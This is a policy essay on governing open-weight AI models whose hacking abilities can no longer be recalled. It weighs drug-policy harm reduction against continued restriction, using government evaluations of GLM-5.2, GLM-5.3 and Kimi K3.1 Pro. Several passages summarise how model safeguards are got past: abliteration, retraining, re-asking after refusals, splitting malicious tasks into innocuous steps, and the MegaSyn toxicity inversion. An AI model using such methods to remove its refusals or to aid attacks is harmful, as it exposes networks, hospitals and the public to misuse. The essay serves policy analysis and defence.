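# Governing AI Capabilities That Can No Longer Be Contained: Lessons from Harm Reduction

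## What it means for an AI capability to spread beyond recall

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine what the model can do. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the file on its own servers and customers send requests to it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A hospital can then use the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and a researcher can examine how it works. But if a published model turns out to help people break into computer networks, neither its developer nor any government can recall it. Policymakers then need an aim other than keeping the model from people who would misuse it.

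Public health officials have long dealt with activities they cannot stop, and one of their answers is harm reduction, which is policy that lowers the damage from an activity without making less of the activity its condition or main goal. The standard example is giving sterile syringes to people who inject heroin, so that they don't catch HIV from shared needles even if they go on injecting. *Drawing on Black and Queer Communities’ Harm Reduction Histories* (Johnson and Sue, 2024) traces the earliest efforts to the Netherlands in the 1980s, where the Junky Union worked with community health workers to distribute syringes to prevent HIV and hepatitis B. In Britain, health workers in Liverpool opened a syringe exchange in 1986, and two years later the government's advisers on drugs concluded that HIV was a greater danger to public health than drug use. The older approach, use reduction, aims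 at fewer users or less use. Drug-policy scholars sometimes write total harm as users times uses per user times average harm per use, and harm reduction tries to shrink the last factor. Johnson and Sue insist that harm reduction is more than a technique, because it began as mutual aid among people who used drugs, often illegally, and officials took it up later.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

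A company that runs a closed model receives every request on its own machines, so it can watch for misuse, filter out suspicious requests, ban customers, repair safeguards that someone has bypassed, and, as a last resort, switch the model off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

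In the summer of 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not see what they asked the model, nor could it see what a criminal group asked if the group ran the model the same way.

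Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights when they are copied, but it offers little protection. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, or remove the refusals with a technique called abliteration. Often neither is necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without the malicious wording.

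Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.2's successor, *GLM-5.3*, lists 410,074 downloads in a single month and 37 compressed versions already posted by other people. A download count overstates the number of separate holders, since one user may fetch a file many times, but a few dozen copies on private machines would be enough to defeat a recall.

The spread of an AI capability becomes irreversible when so many people have it that no authority can withdraw it. This can happen through copying, but also because several developers can build similar systems independently. If every copy of GLM-5.3 vanished overnight, other developers would still know how to build something like it, and several were close to doing so. On this ground, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number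 of advanced developers grows. They urge reducing the expected damage from a given level of diffusion instead, an approach close to harm reduction.

### What misuse still requires

A model on a disk does nothing by itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's capability as a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs in place, AI supplies others, and the remaining gap consists of skills and resources the actor still lacks. When a capability spreads beyond recall, only the rungs the model supplies can't be taken back.

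Computing power is the most obvious of the rest. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights alone fill about 750 gigabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, in that form on data-centre processors. Few people own such machines, but many can rent them cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for about $1,000 each. So price will not stop many people. But a supplier who rents out the machines knows who paid, which makes the supplier a chokepoint, meaning a service or material that misuse still needs and that someone can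 control. It is uncertain how long this will last, because *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

A hacking model also needs software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. This software affects performance a good deal. CAISI thinks differences in such software, in the instructions and in how much text the model could use probably explain why its scores on one standard programming test are lower than other evaluators'. The software is a poor target for control, though, because good versions are widely available. Z.ai ran most of its hacking tests inside Claude Code, a product of its American rival Anthropic, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's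 government that used open-source AI agents.

Skill has kept more of its value, at least as of the summer. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 matched a strong closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, so a skilled attacker would have had to take over. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking ability for that step or the ability to stick to a long plan. The difference matters because developers are improving models' ability to do long tasks in general, for reasons unrelated to hacking.

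Criminals also need a business. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe describes an underground economy of access brokers, payment channels and marketplaces for cyber-weapons. He is not much reassured by this, because he thinks no single task holds most of this economy back and private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Finally, criminals need a vulnerable target. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-run real network. An exploit also fails against a machine whose owner has patched the flaw.

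### A moving frontier and a fixed level

Whether restriction can work depends largely on its target. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at any given time, while a fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

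Training the best model in the world takes more money and computing power every year, but matching a level of capability that somebody has already reached takes less each year. A government that wants to limit who can compete at the frontier therefore has to find a few very large clusters, perhaps with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips each, and export controls on chips are at least a plausible tool. A government that wants to keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's reach has to find smaller clusters each year, and eventually ones as small as eight graphics processors in a basement.

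Toner uses uranium as a comparison. If the amount and enrichment needed for a bomb kept dropping, inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is one reason nonproliferation (policy that tries to stop a capability from reaching more actors) has had a chance of working there.

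The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling because chips improve and later developers can learn from earlier developers' methods and sometimes train on their models' outputs. Better training can also greatly improve capability without a larger model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105. The price of using a given level of capability is falling too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

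In a footnote, Toner considers the objection that the frontier is still what counts if defenders always have the best model, because they can use it to protect against everything weaker. She grants that this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. But a better model does not by itself get patches installed on a water company's old computers, so the objection seems weakest where defence is slowest. Toner also limits her claim to misuse by people, and does not think it carries over to the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

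### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking has tested the fixed-level argument sooner than most people expected. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, and it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, to let them find flaws first.

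On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model on finding vulnerabilities, but reported that its hacking ability developed faster than expected. According to Axios, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over use and modification once the weights were out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks of evaluation.

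ExploitBench gives a rough measure of how close GLM-5.3 brought the public to the ability Anthropic had withheld with Mythos Preview. It scores how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%, and Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4%. The set-ups differ, and Z.ai's seems more generous, since it gave GLM-5.2 a score three points above CAISI's. Even so, by this test, nearly all of an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April was available for download less than five months later.

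Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude, so the comparison calls for some caution, but both government institutes also describe the weakness of safeguards in downloadable weights.

A stronger open model followed about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's weights. In late October Moonshot AI, also of Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It did so by cutting hacking data before the open release, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The weights came out on 4 November. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude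 Mythos 5* (2026) put the model level with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, which had stronger security than the earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model finished AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's cuts may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous, but it still matched what the best closed models could do five months earlier.

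### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators measure the lag in roughly the same way, by finding how long ago a closed model first did as well as a given open model does now. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and as one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to a model from February 2026 in hacking and to one from December 2025 in overall ability. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and, according to Fasano and colleagues, ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking.

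Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used it to measure general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) used a hacking version in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) made his own calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

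| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

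Much of the spread comes from which ability is measured. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But it scored only 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking, where top US models averaged 76.2%, as reported in Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap also varies between the steps of hacking. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but far worse at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%).

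CAISI and Epoch AI disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general. Part of the reason may be that some tests are secret. CAISI's general score includes an unpublished programming test, which no developer can have trained on. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 60.7% to 80.1% for three closed models. Public tests probably inflate every model's score, and may inflate those of trailing models more. The choice of index also matters. The forum post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redraws the lag with Epoch AI's index in place of the Artificial Analysis one and gets a visibly different curve.

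The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos Preview was announced in April but withheld, so counting from its announcement gives a longer lag. His two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro also show that a lag is shortest on the day the weights are released and grows daily until the next open release. For hacking, the evidence supports little more precision than "four to seven months."

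The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays steady. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models had made in the spring. By December, AISI had found that the gap had broadly held and that the hacking ability anyone could download had risen with the frontier.

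## The case for reducing damage while leaving availability alone

Even if the AI models anyone can download get better at hacking every few months, and no authority can recall them, governments can still make attacks harder to attempt, less likely to succeed and quicker to recover from. The strictest version of this view takes access as given and aims only to reduce damage. Few people who write about AI go that far. Most argue for adaptation or for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harmful uses of a technology, and they rarely use the term harm reduction. The comparison with drug policy is therefore an analogy, and it fits better in some places than in others. But drug researchers worked out the arithmetic of reducing damage without reducing access long before the problem arose with AI, so this section starts with their work.

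### Users, uses and harm per use

Drug policy has often had a single measure of success, the number of users. In 1995 a public-health working group proposed another, in a passage that Marlatt, in *Harm Reduction* (1996), quotes. The group defined the total harm from drugs as total use times the average harm per unit of use, so that policy can lower it through either number. Robert MacCoun, a Berkeley professor of law and public policy, divided total use further. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) he separated three strategies: discouraging people from a risky behaviour, getting them to do it less, and reducing the harm when they do it. He argued that a policy can combine them. In *Drug War Heresies* (2001), MacCoun and Peter Reuter of the University of Maryland turned this into the formula that the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter on tobacco,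 credits to them:

Total harm = users × uses per user × harm per use

*Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) distinguishes micro harm reduction, which lowers the average harm per dose to users and bystanders, from macro harm reduction, which lowers total harm. A sterile syringe directly lowers the harm per dose, but its effect on total harm also depends on how drug use changes.

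Confusing micro harm (per user) with macro harm (in total) can lead to odd results. *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) criticises a prominent ranking that gave tobacco a harm score of 26 and the sedative GHB 19. Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, so hardly anyone would believe that tobacco did only a third more damage to the country. The ranking had measured harm to users per person and harm to others mostly in total, then added them together. The paper also points out that micro and macro harm can move in opposite directions. Making a drug more dangerous hurts those who keep taking it, but may deter so many others that total harm falls.

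The macro standard is neutral about methods. MacCoun and Martin apply it to policing and prevention as readily as to needle exchanges, and the National Academies chapter allows that a policy aimed only at abstinence might reduce total harm the most. So the formula by itself gives no reason to leave availability alone. The argument for doing so also needs the premise that policy can't do much about the number of users. People dispute that premise for heroin, but it is much harder to dispute for a set of weights that thousands of people have already copied. In that case, effort spent on the other factors looks more effective.

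### How much extra use a safeguard can absorb

Suppose 1,000 people each use a drug 100 times a year, and one use in a thousand causes some harm. That makes 100,000 uses and 100 harms. If a programme cuts harm per use by 40% and use stays the same, 60 harms remain. But the programme may attract new users, or make existing users less careful about how often they use the drug. Total harm returns to 100 only when the number of uses reaches about 166,700, a rise of roughly 67%. In general, if a measure cuts harm per use by a fraction *c*, use has to grow by *c*/(1 − *c*) to cancel the gain.

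| Cut in harm per use | Rise in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 400% |

A rise in use can therefore easily cancel the benefit of weak safeguards, but it would have to be very large to cancel that of strong ones. Total use is the number of users multiplied by how often each person uses the capability, so modest increases in both can produce a large one. If the programme brought in 30% more users and everyone used the capability 30% more often, total use would rise by 69%, enough to cancel the gain.

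Real policies can change use by amounts in this range. MacCoun (2011), in *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, polled four experts on the economics of drugs, added his own estimates, and calculated that the lower price of legal cannabis in California might raise demand by around 35%. With effects other than price included, he thought something near a doubling was plausible, though he declined to predict it. A 40% cut in harm per use would still reduce total harm if use rose by 35%, but not if it doubled. People may respond to a safer activity by doing it more often or less carefully, which researchers call risk compensation. The size of this response has to be measured, and the National Academies chapter warns that it may differ between fields and between groups of people.

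Averages also hide differences between users. MacCoun and Martin note that for most drugs a minority of users consumes most of the quantity, so harm is concentrated among the heaviest users. Suppose that the 500 lightest users in the example account for only 5,000 of the 100,000 uses. If a campaign persuaded all of them to quit, the number of users would fall by half and total harm by 5%. According to MacCoun and Martin, this pattern explains why cocaine-related harm stayed high while the number of users was falling. Reuter and MacCoun (1995), in *Lessons From the Absence of Harm Reduction in American Drug Policy*, likewise observed that American drug use declined over a decade while the severity of the drug problem hardly changed.

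The same probably holds for hacking models. A download count is a poor measure of damage if a few dozen criminal groups cause most of it. Policies that reduce the number of casual users would then look effective but prevent little damage.

### From drug use to AI misuse

Most uses of a capable model hurt nobody, so the natural unit for AI is the attempt at misuse:

Total damage = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

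In an invented example, 1% of 10,000 phishing campaigns a year succeed, at an average cost of $100,000, so the damage comes to $10 million. If separate measures cut the number of campaigns, the success rate and the cost per success by 30% each, there are 7,000 campaigns, 0.7% of them succeed and each success costs $70,000. The damage falls by about two thirds, to about $3.4 million. The most attractive feature of this approach is that many organisations can each do something modest without waiting for the others.

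The weak point is the first factor, the number of attempts. If attempts nearly triple, the damage returns to $10 million despite all three measures. A heroin user can inject only so many times a day, but an automated attacker has no such limit, and the price of an attempt is falling fast. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with a closed model costs as much as about seventy with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model is weaker and achieves less per attempt.

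Defences that only lower an attacker's odds also help less when it is easy to try again. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts on the same hospital, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance of a breach is 87%. Halving the chance per attempt to 1% only lowers that to 63%. A patch that closes the hole completely, or an alarm that ends the campaign after the third failed attempt, protects the hospital far more than a defence that makes every attempt somewhat harder.

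The analogy with drugs also fails on incentives. A sterile syringe protects the person who uses it, so someone who injects heroin has a good reason to take one, but a criminal gains nothing from making an attack less damaging. Caulkins and colleagues make the general point that harm to other people adds to the total but does not change the user's incentives. An AI version of harm reduction therefore has to work through potential targets such as hospitals, software companies, banks and water utilities. One advantage is that nobody needs to find the attackers or win their trust. A serious drawback is that attackers, unlike HIV, study defences and look for ways round them.

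The case for harm reduction in drug policy also rests partly on harm that prohibition itself causes. MacCoun, Reuter and the economist Thomas Schelling listed nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm and concluded that over half came mainly from the drug's illegality or the enforcement of the law. No comparable share of the harm from hacking comes from the laws against it. Restrictions on AI do have drawbacks, mostly lost benefits and intrusive oversight, but relaxing them would not by itself prevent many attacks.

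Harm reduction fits AI better than drugs in one respect, because some people object to drugs for reasons other than their consequences. MacCoun and Reuter asked readers to imagine Rhapsodol, a drug that has no after-effects and gives half an hour of beautiful imagery to anyone who sits still. The harm formula does not address the objections of people who would still ban it. Probably few people would object to a model on someone's laptop if every attack with it were certain to fail.

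### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues built the most systematic framework for reducing the damage after an AI capability has spread. They trace a chain from a capability's development, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then to the wider impact. In their terms, capability-modifying measures act on development or diffusion, such as by training a model to refuse or selling access only through a monitored service. Adaptation covers measures that act later in the chain, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

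One of their examples is spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors messages to particular people to trick them into giving up access. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, gets into its systems, and sells the stolen designs to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses. Society can intervene at three points.

- **Avoid** the harmful use. The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes punishment likely enough to put people off.
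- **Defend** against the initial harm. Staff get training and software that flags suspicious messages, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** the impact. The company has planted misleading documents among the real ones. The government, for its part, makes it less tempting for employees with unwritten know-how to go and work for the buyer.

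These correspond roughly to the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. People tend to overlook the remedies. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power in hospitals and drills for restarting the power grid, both of which would also be useful after a storm. They offer these examples to show how the framework helps people think of options, and don't vouch for any individual measure.

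Choosing and updating the measures takes a three-step cycle. Somebody has to identify and assess the risks, find and evaluate possible responses, and then put the chosen ones into practice and measure whether they work. In this framework, resilience is society's capacity to keep the cycle going. The cycle can break down at any step because institutions lack money or technical staff, countries fail to coordinate, or the people who understand a risk are not those who could act on it. Effective measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood.

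One argument for adaptation is that restriction is hard. Another is that restriction removes good uses along with bad ones. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, that may hinder terrorists, but it also hinders medical students and vaccine researchers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) thinks disruptive AI incidents may become permanent, so AI's value to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after the costs of accidents and misuse.

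Road safety is the favourite precedent for this approach. In AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi points out that road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then fell from about 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Proponents of the damage-first view hope for the same outcome with AI, with total harm falling as availability rises. The precedent also suggests that this could take a long time, since cars were on the roads for decades before deaths began to fall.

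Adaptation does not replace controls. Bernardi and colleagues present it as a complement, and they recommend that developers release models in stages to give everyone else time to adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for governing open-weight models, describes preparation for the remaining risks as "not a concession to failure" but says it must reinforce efforts to govern AI at the source.

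### Using the months before a capability spreads

Toner is more specific about timing. She would use the adaptation buffer, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how an economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch, but much of the work she lists needs no AI.

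Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to end it later through limited, targeted efforts to delay wide availability, which is why she values the usual practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. The other is to start it earlier by forecasting particular dangerous capabilities before they arrive. AI companies' tests of how much their models help people make biological weapons help with this forecasting. In April 2025, she thought the warning for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, was already clear enough that the buffer had begun.

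So her position is some way from leaving availability alone. She says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want open releases delayed by a year or two, which is close to her own view. Her disagreement is with people who want to keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation indefinitely.

The length of the buffer matters most, and between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 it was less than five months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate research priority because prevention alone was proving insufficient, and it puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A few months is enough to patch a browser but far too short to retrain the staff of every water company. With a gap this short, forecasting can help more than delay. A reliable warning a year before Mythos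 Preview would have given defenders about 17 months instead of five. But reliable warnings are rare, and GLM-5.3's hacking ability surprised even its own developer.

Toner admits that the strategy may fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, and she doesn't like the odds in that case. Even one threat at a time could be too much if operators of critical infrastructure are very slow to change. She also worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something similar has since happened on a small scale. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by training the same base model further, and anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough computing power and the right expertise could have attempted the same. There would have been no buffer for a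 capability that appeared that way.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that publishing weights can strengthen a society's defences in ways that closed models cannot, but that net risk falls only if those defences spread and improve faster than open models do and faster than attackers obtain those models. It is unclear whether this condition holds for hacking today. It probably does for large software companies, which can test their own code with the best models, but probably not for small organisations with old equipment.

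### One barrier or many

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists at Princeton, defend resilience on different grounds in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They object that nonproliferation relies on a single control, restricting access to the capability, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so a technical advance that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation entirely, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Defences that are spread out fail one at a time, and they work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none.

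Kapoor and Narayanan also make an argument about liberty. They think government action needs more justification the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect demands to escalate towards licences for releasing models and limits on what researchers may publish, because a gap of a few months will not satisfy anyone who wants permanent control. Critics could reply that a targeted delay, such as the one Toner proposes, need not escalate. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some such measures can help, and their fear applies mainly to proposals without a clear stopping point.

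Their main precedent comes from computer security. When worms spread across the early internet, the lasting response was better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Automated testing tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it breaks, have also found flaws for years at a scale no human can match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

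The fuzzer comparison is good but incomplete. A fuzzer finds places where a program crashes, and turning a crash into a working attack used to take a skilled person. GLM-5.3 can do a good deal of that second step cheaply, so attackers gain more from it than they did from fuzzers. Software companies also ran the fuzzers and shipped the repairs, whereas the organisations most at risk, such as schools and small hospitals, have to install them. Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede the point. They expect a rough transition, recall that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in real danger. They regard Anthropic's Project Glasswing as important but insufficient. They would add AI-assisted attack testing for organisations that can't defend themselves, and bug bounties that cover much more than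 technology companies' products.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments haven't paid for resilience because it requires so many people to cooperate. Legislators must pass laws and find money, agencies must work together, and someone must run early-warning systems and get information quickly to thousands of local organisations. In the United States, vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades make this work slow. Restricting a handful of AI companies looks easier, since the executive branch can act alone, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. It is also more satisfying, because the burden falls on the firms that created the risk.

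This explanation is convincing, but it is awkward for their own proposal, which depends on the administrative capacity they say the country lacks. They answer that governments will need that capacity for every later technology too, so they should start building it. That is a good reason to start, but it doesn't help a hospital whose attackers will have a better model next spring. Delaying the next model by a few more months could help that hospital more than a well-designed programme that arrives in three years. But an executive order could do very little about models people have already downloaded.

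## The case for continuing to restrict access

Most advocates of restriction accept that nobody can recall a downloaded model. They want to control models that developers have not yet built or published, and the chips, materials and services needed to do harm with models already released. Their worries range from phishing to human extinction. A restriction meant to prevent phishing has to last only until companies improve their defences, but one meant to prevent extinction might have to last for decades.

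### Chips, weights and safeguards

Toner opposes indefinite nonproliferation but lays out the argument for it. AI is getting much better at coding and science, which could make it far easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. There are enough malicious people that some will try. Society can't reliably stop them, and one attack could kill thousands or even millions. So the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models from spreading widely. Toner thinks everything before the conclusion is basically right.

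*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, makes a clear case for continuing to restrict access. It deals with rivalry between great powers separately, through deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Its nonproliferation policy is aimed at terrorists and other malicious groups, and has three pillars. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them from people who would misuse them. Information security means locking down the weights of models that could help with an attack. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

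Once a developer has published a model's weights, only compute security still offers much protection. Secure servers prevent theft, but a company can still choose to give its model away, and users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Chip tracking could in principle keep an attacker from running that copy, but the attacker can rent processors. The three pillars therefore mainly protect against the next dangerous capability, and only while its developer wants to keep it private.

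### Weighing misuse against use

Restrictions also remove legitimate uses, so someone has to decide when the loss is acceptable. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, proposed a way to decide based on the steps a misuse needs, which they call the Misuse Chain. An actor first needs the capabilities, and AI rarely supplies all of them. Someone who uses a model to design a toxin, for instance, still needs the ingredients and a way to make it. The misuse then does harm by some route, such as people reading a fraudulent message, and the authorities can respond by prosecuting the culprit or changing the rules. The chain resembles the one that Bernardi and colleagues drew a year later, but Anderljung and Hazell use theirs to ask when it is worth intervening at the start, on the capability itself.

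Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between misuse prevented and good use lost the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they write it as a product:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total value of legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction removes divided by the share of the value it removes. (The paper inverts this ratio in one sentence, but its formula works only with the version given here.) The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per unit of benefit lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

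Suppose people use a model a million times a year for legitimate purposes, gaining $1 each time, and 100 times for frauds that cost the victims $2,000 each. The benefits are $1 million and the harm is $200,000, so the Value Ratio (harm divided by benefit) is 0.2. A filter that stops 80% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 80. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, which means the filter prevents 16 times as much harm as it costs users ($160,000 against $10,000). Withdrawing the model would stop all uses and cost five times what it saved. But if each fraud did $200,000 of damage, the harm would be $20 million a year, and even withdrawal would save more than it cost. This is why the same person can defend open models in general and oppose the release of a particularly dangerous one.

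Anderljung and Hazell admit that restrictions on capabilities are often blunt. A question about the best way to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the developer usually can't tell which. People who intervene later know more about what the user actually did. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting a capability when later measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be targeted.

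Phishing fits these conditions poorly, because a phishing email can look much like a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell would still offer advanced language models only through a monitored service, so that the provider can log suspicious requests and investigate people who keep making them. The case for restriction is stronger in chemistry. In 2021 two researchers reversed the scoring in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, a 2015 MacBook had produced more than 40,000 toxins, including some that the program predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell would put programs like MegaSyn behind a service that filters out highly toxic compounds and makes exceptions for approved researchers.

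The same case shows that a restriction may achieve little. The two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and a chip-tracking scheme would not detect a laptop. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is worthwhile even if some get around the limits. They also think controls outside AI, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen orders, probably matter more.

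### Decisions that governments can't reverse

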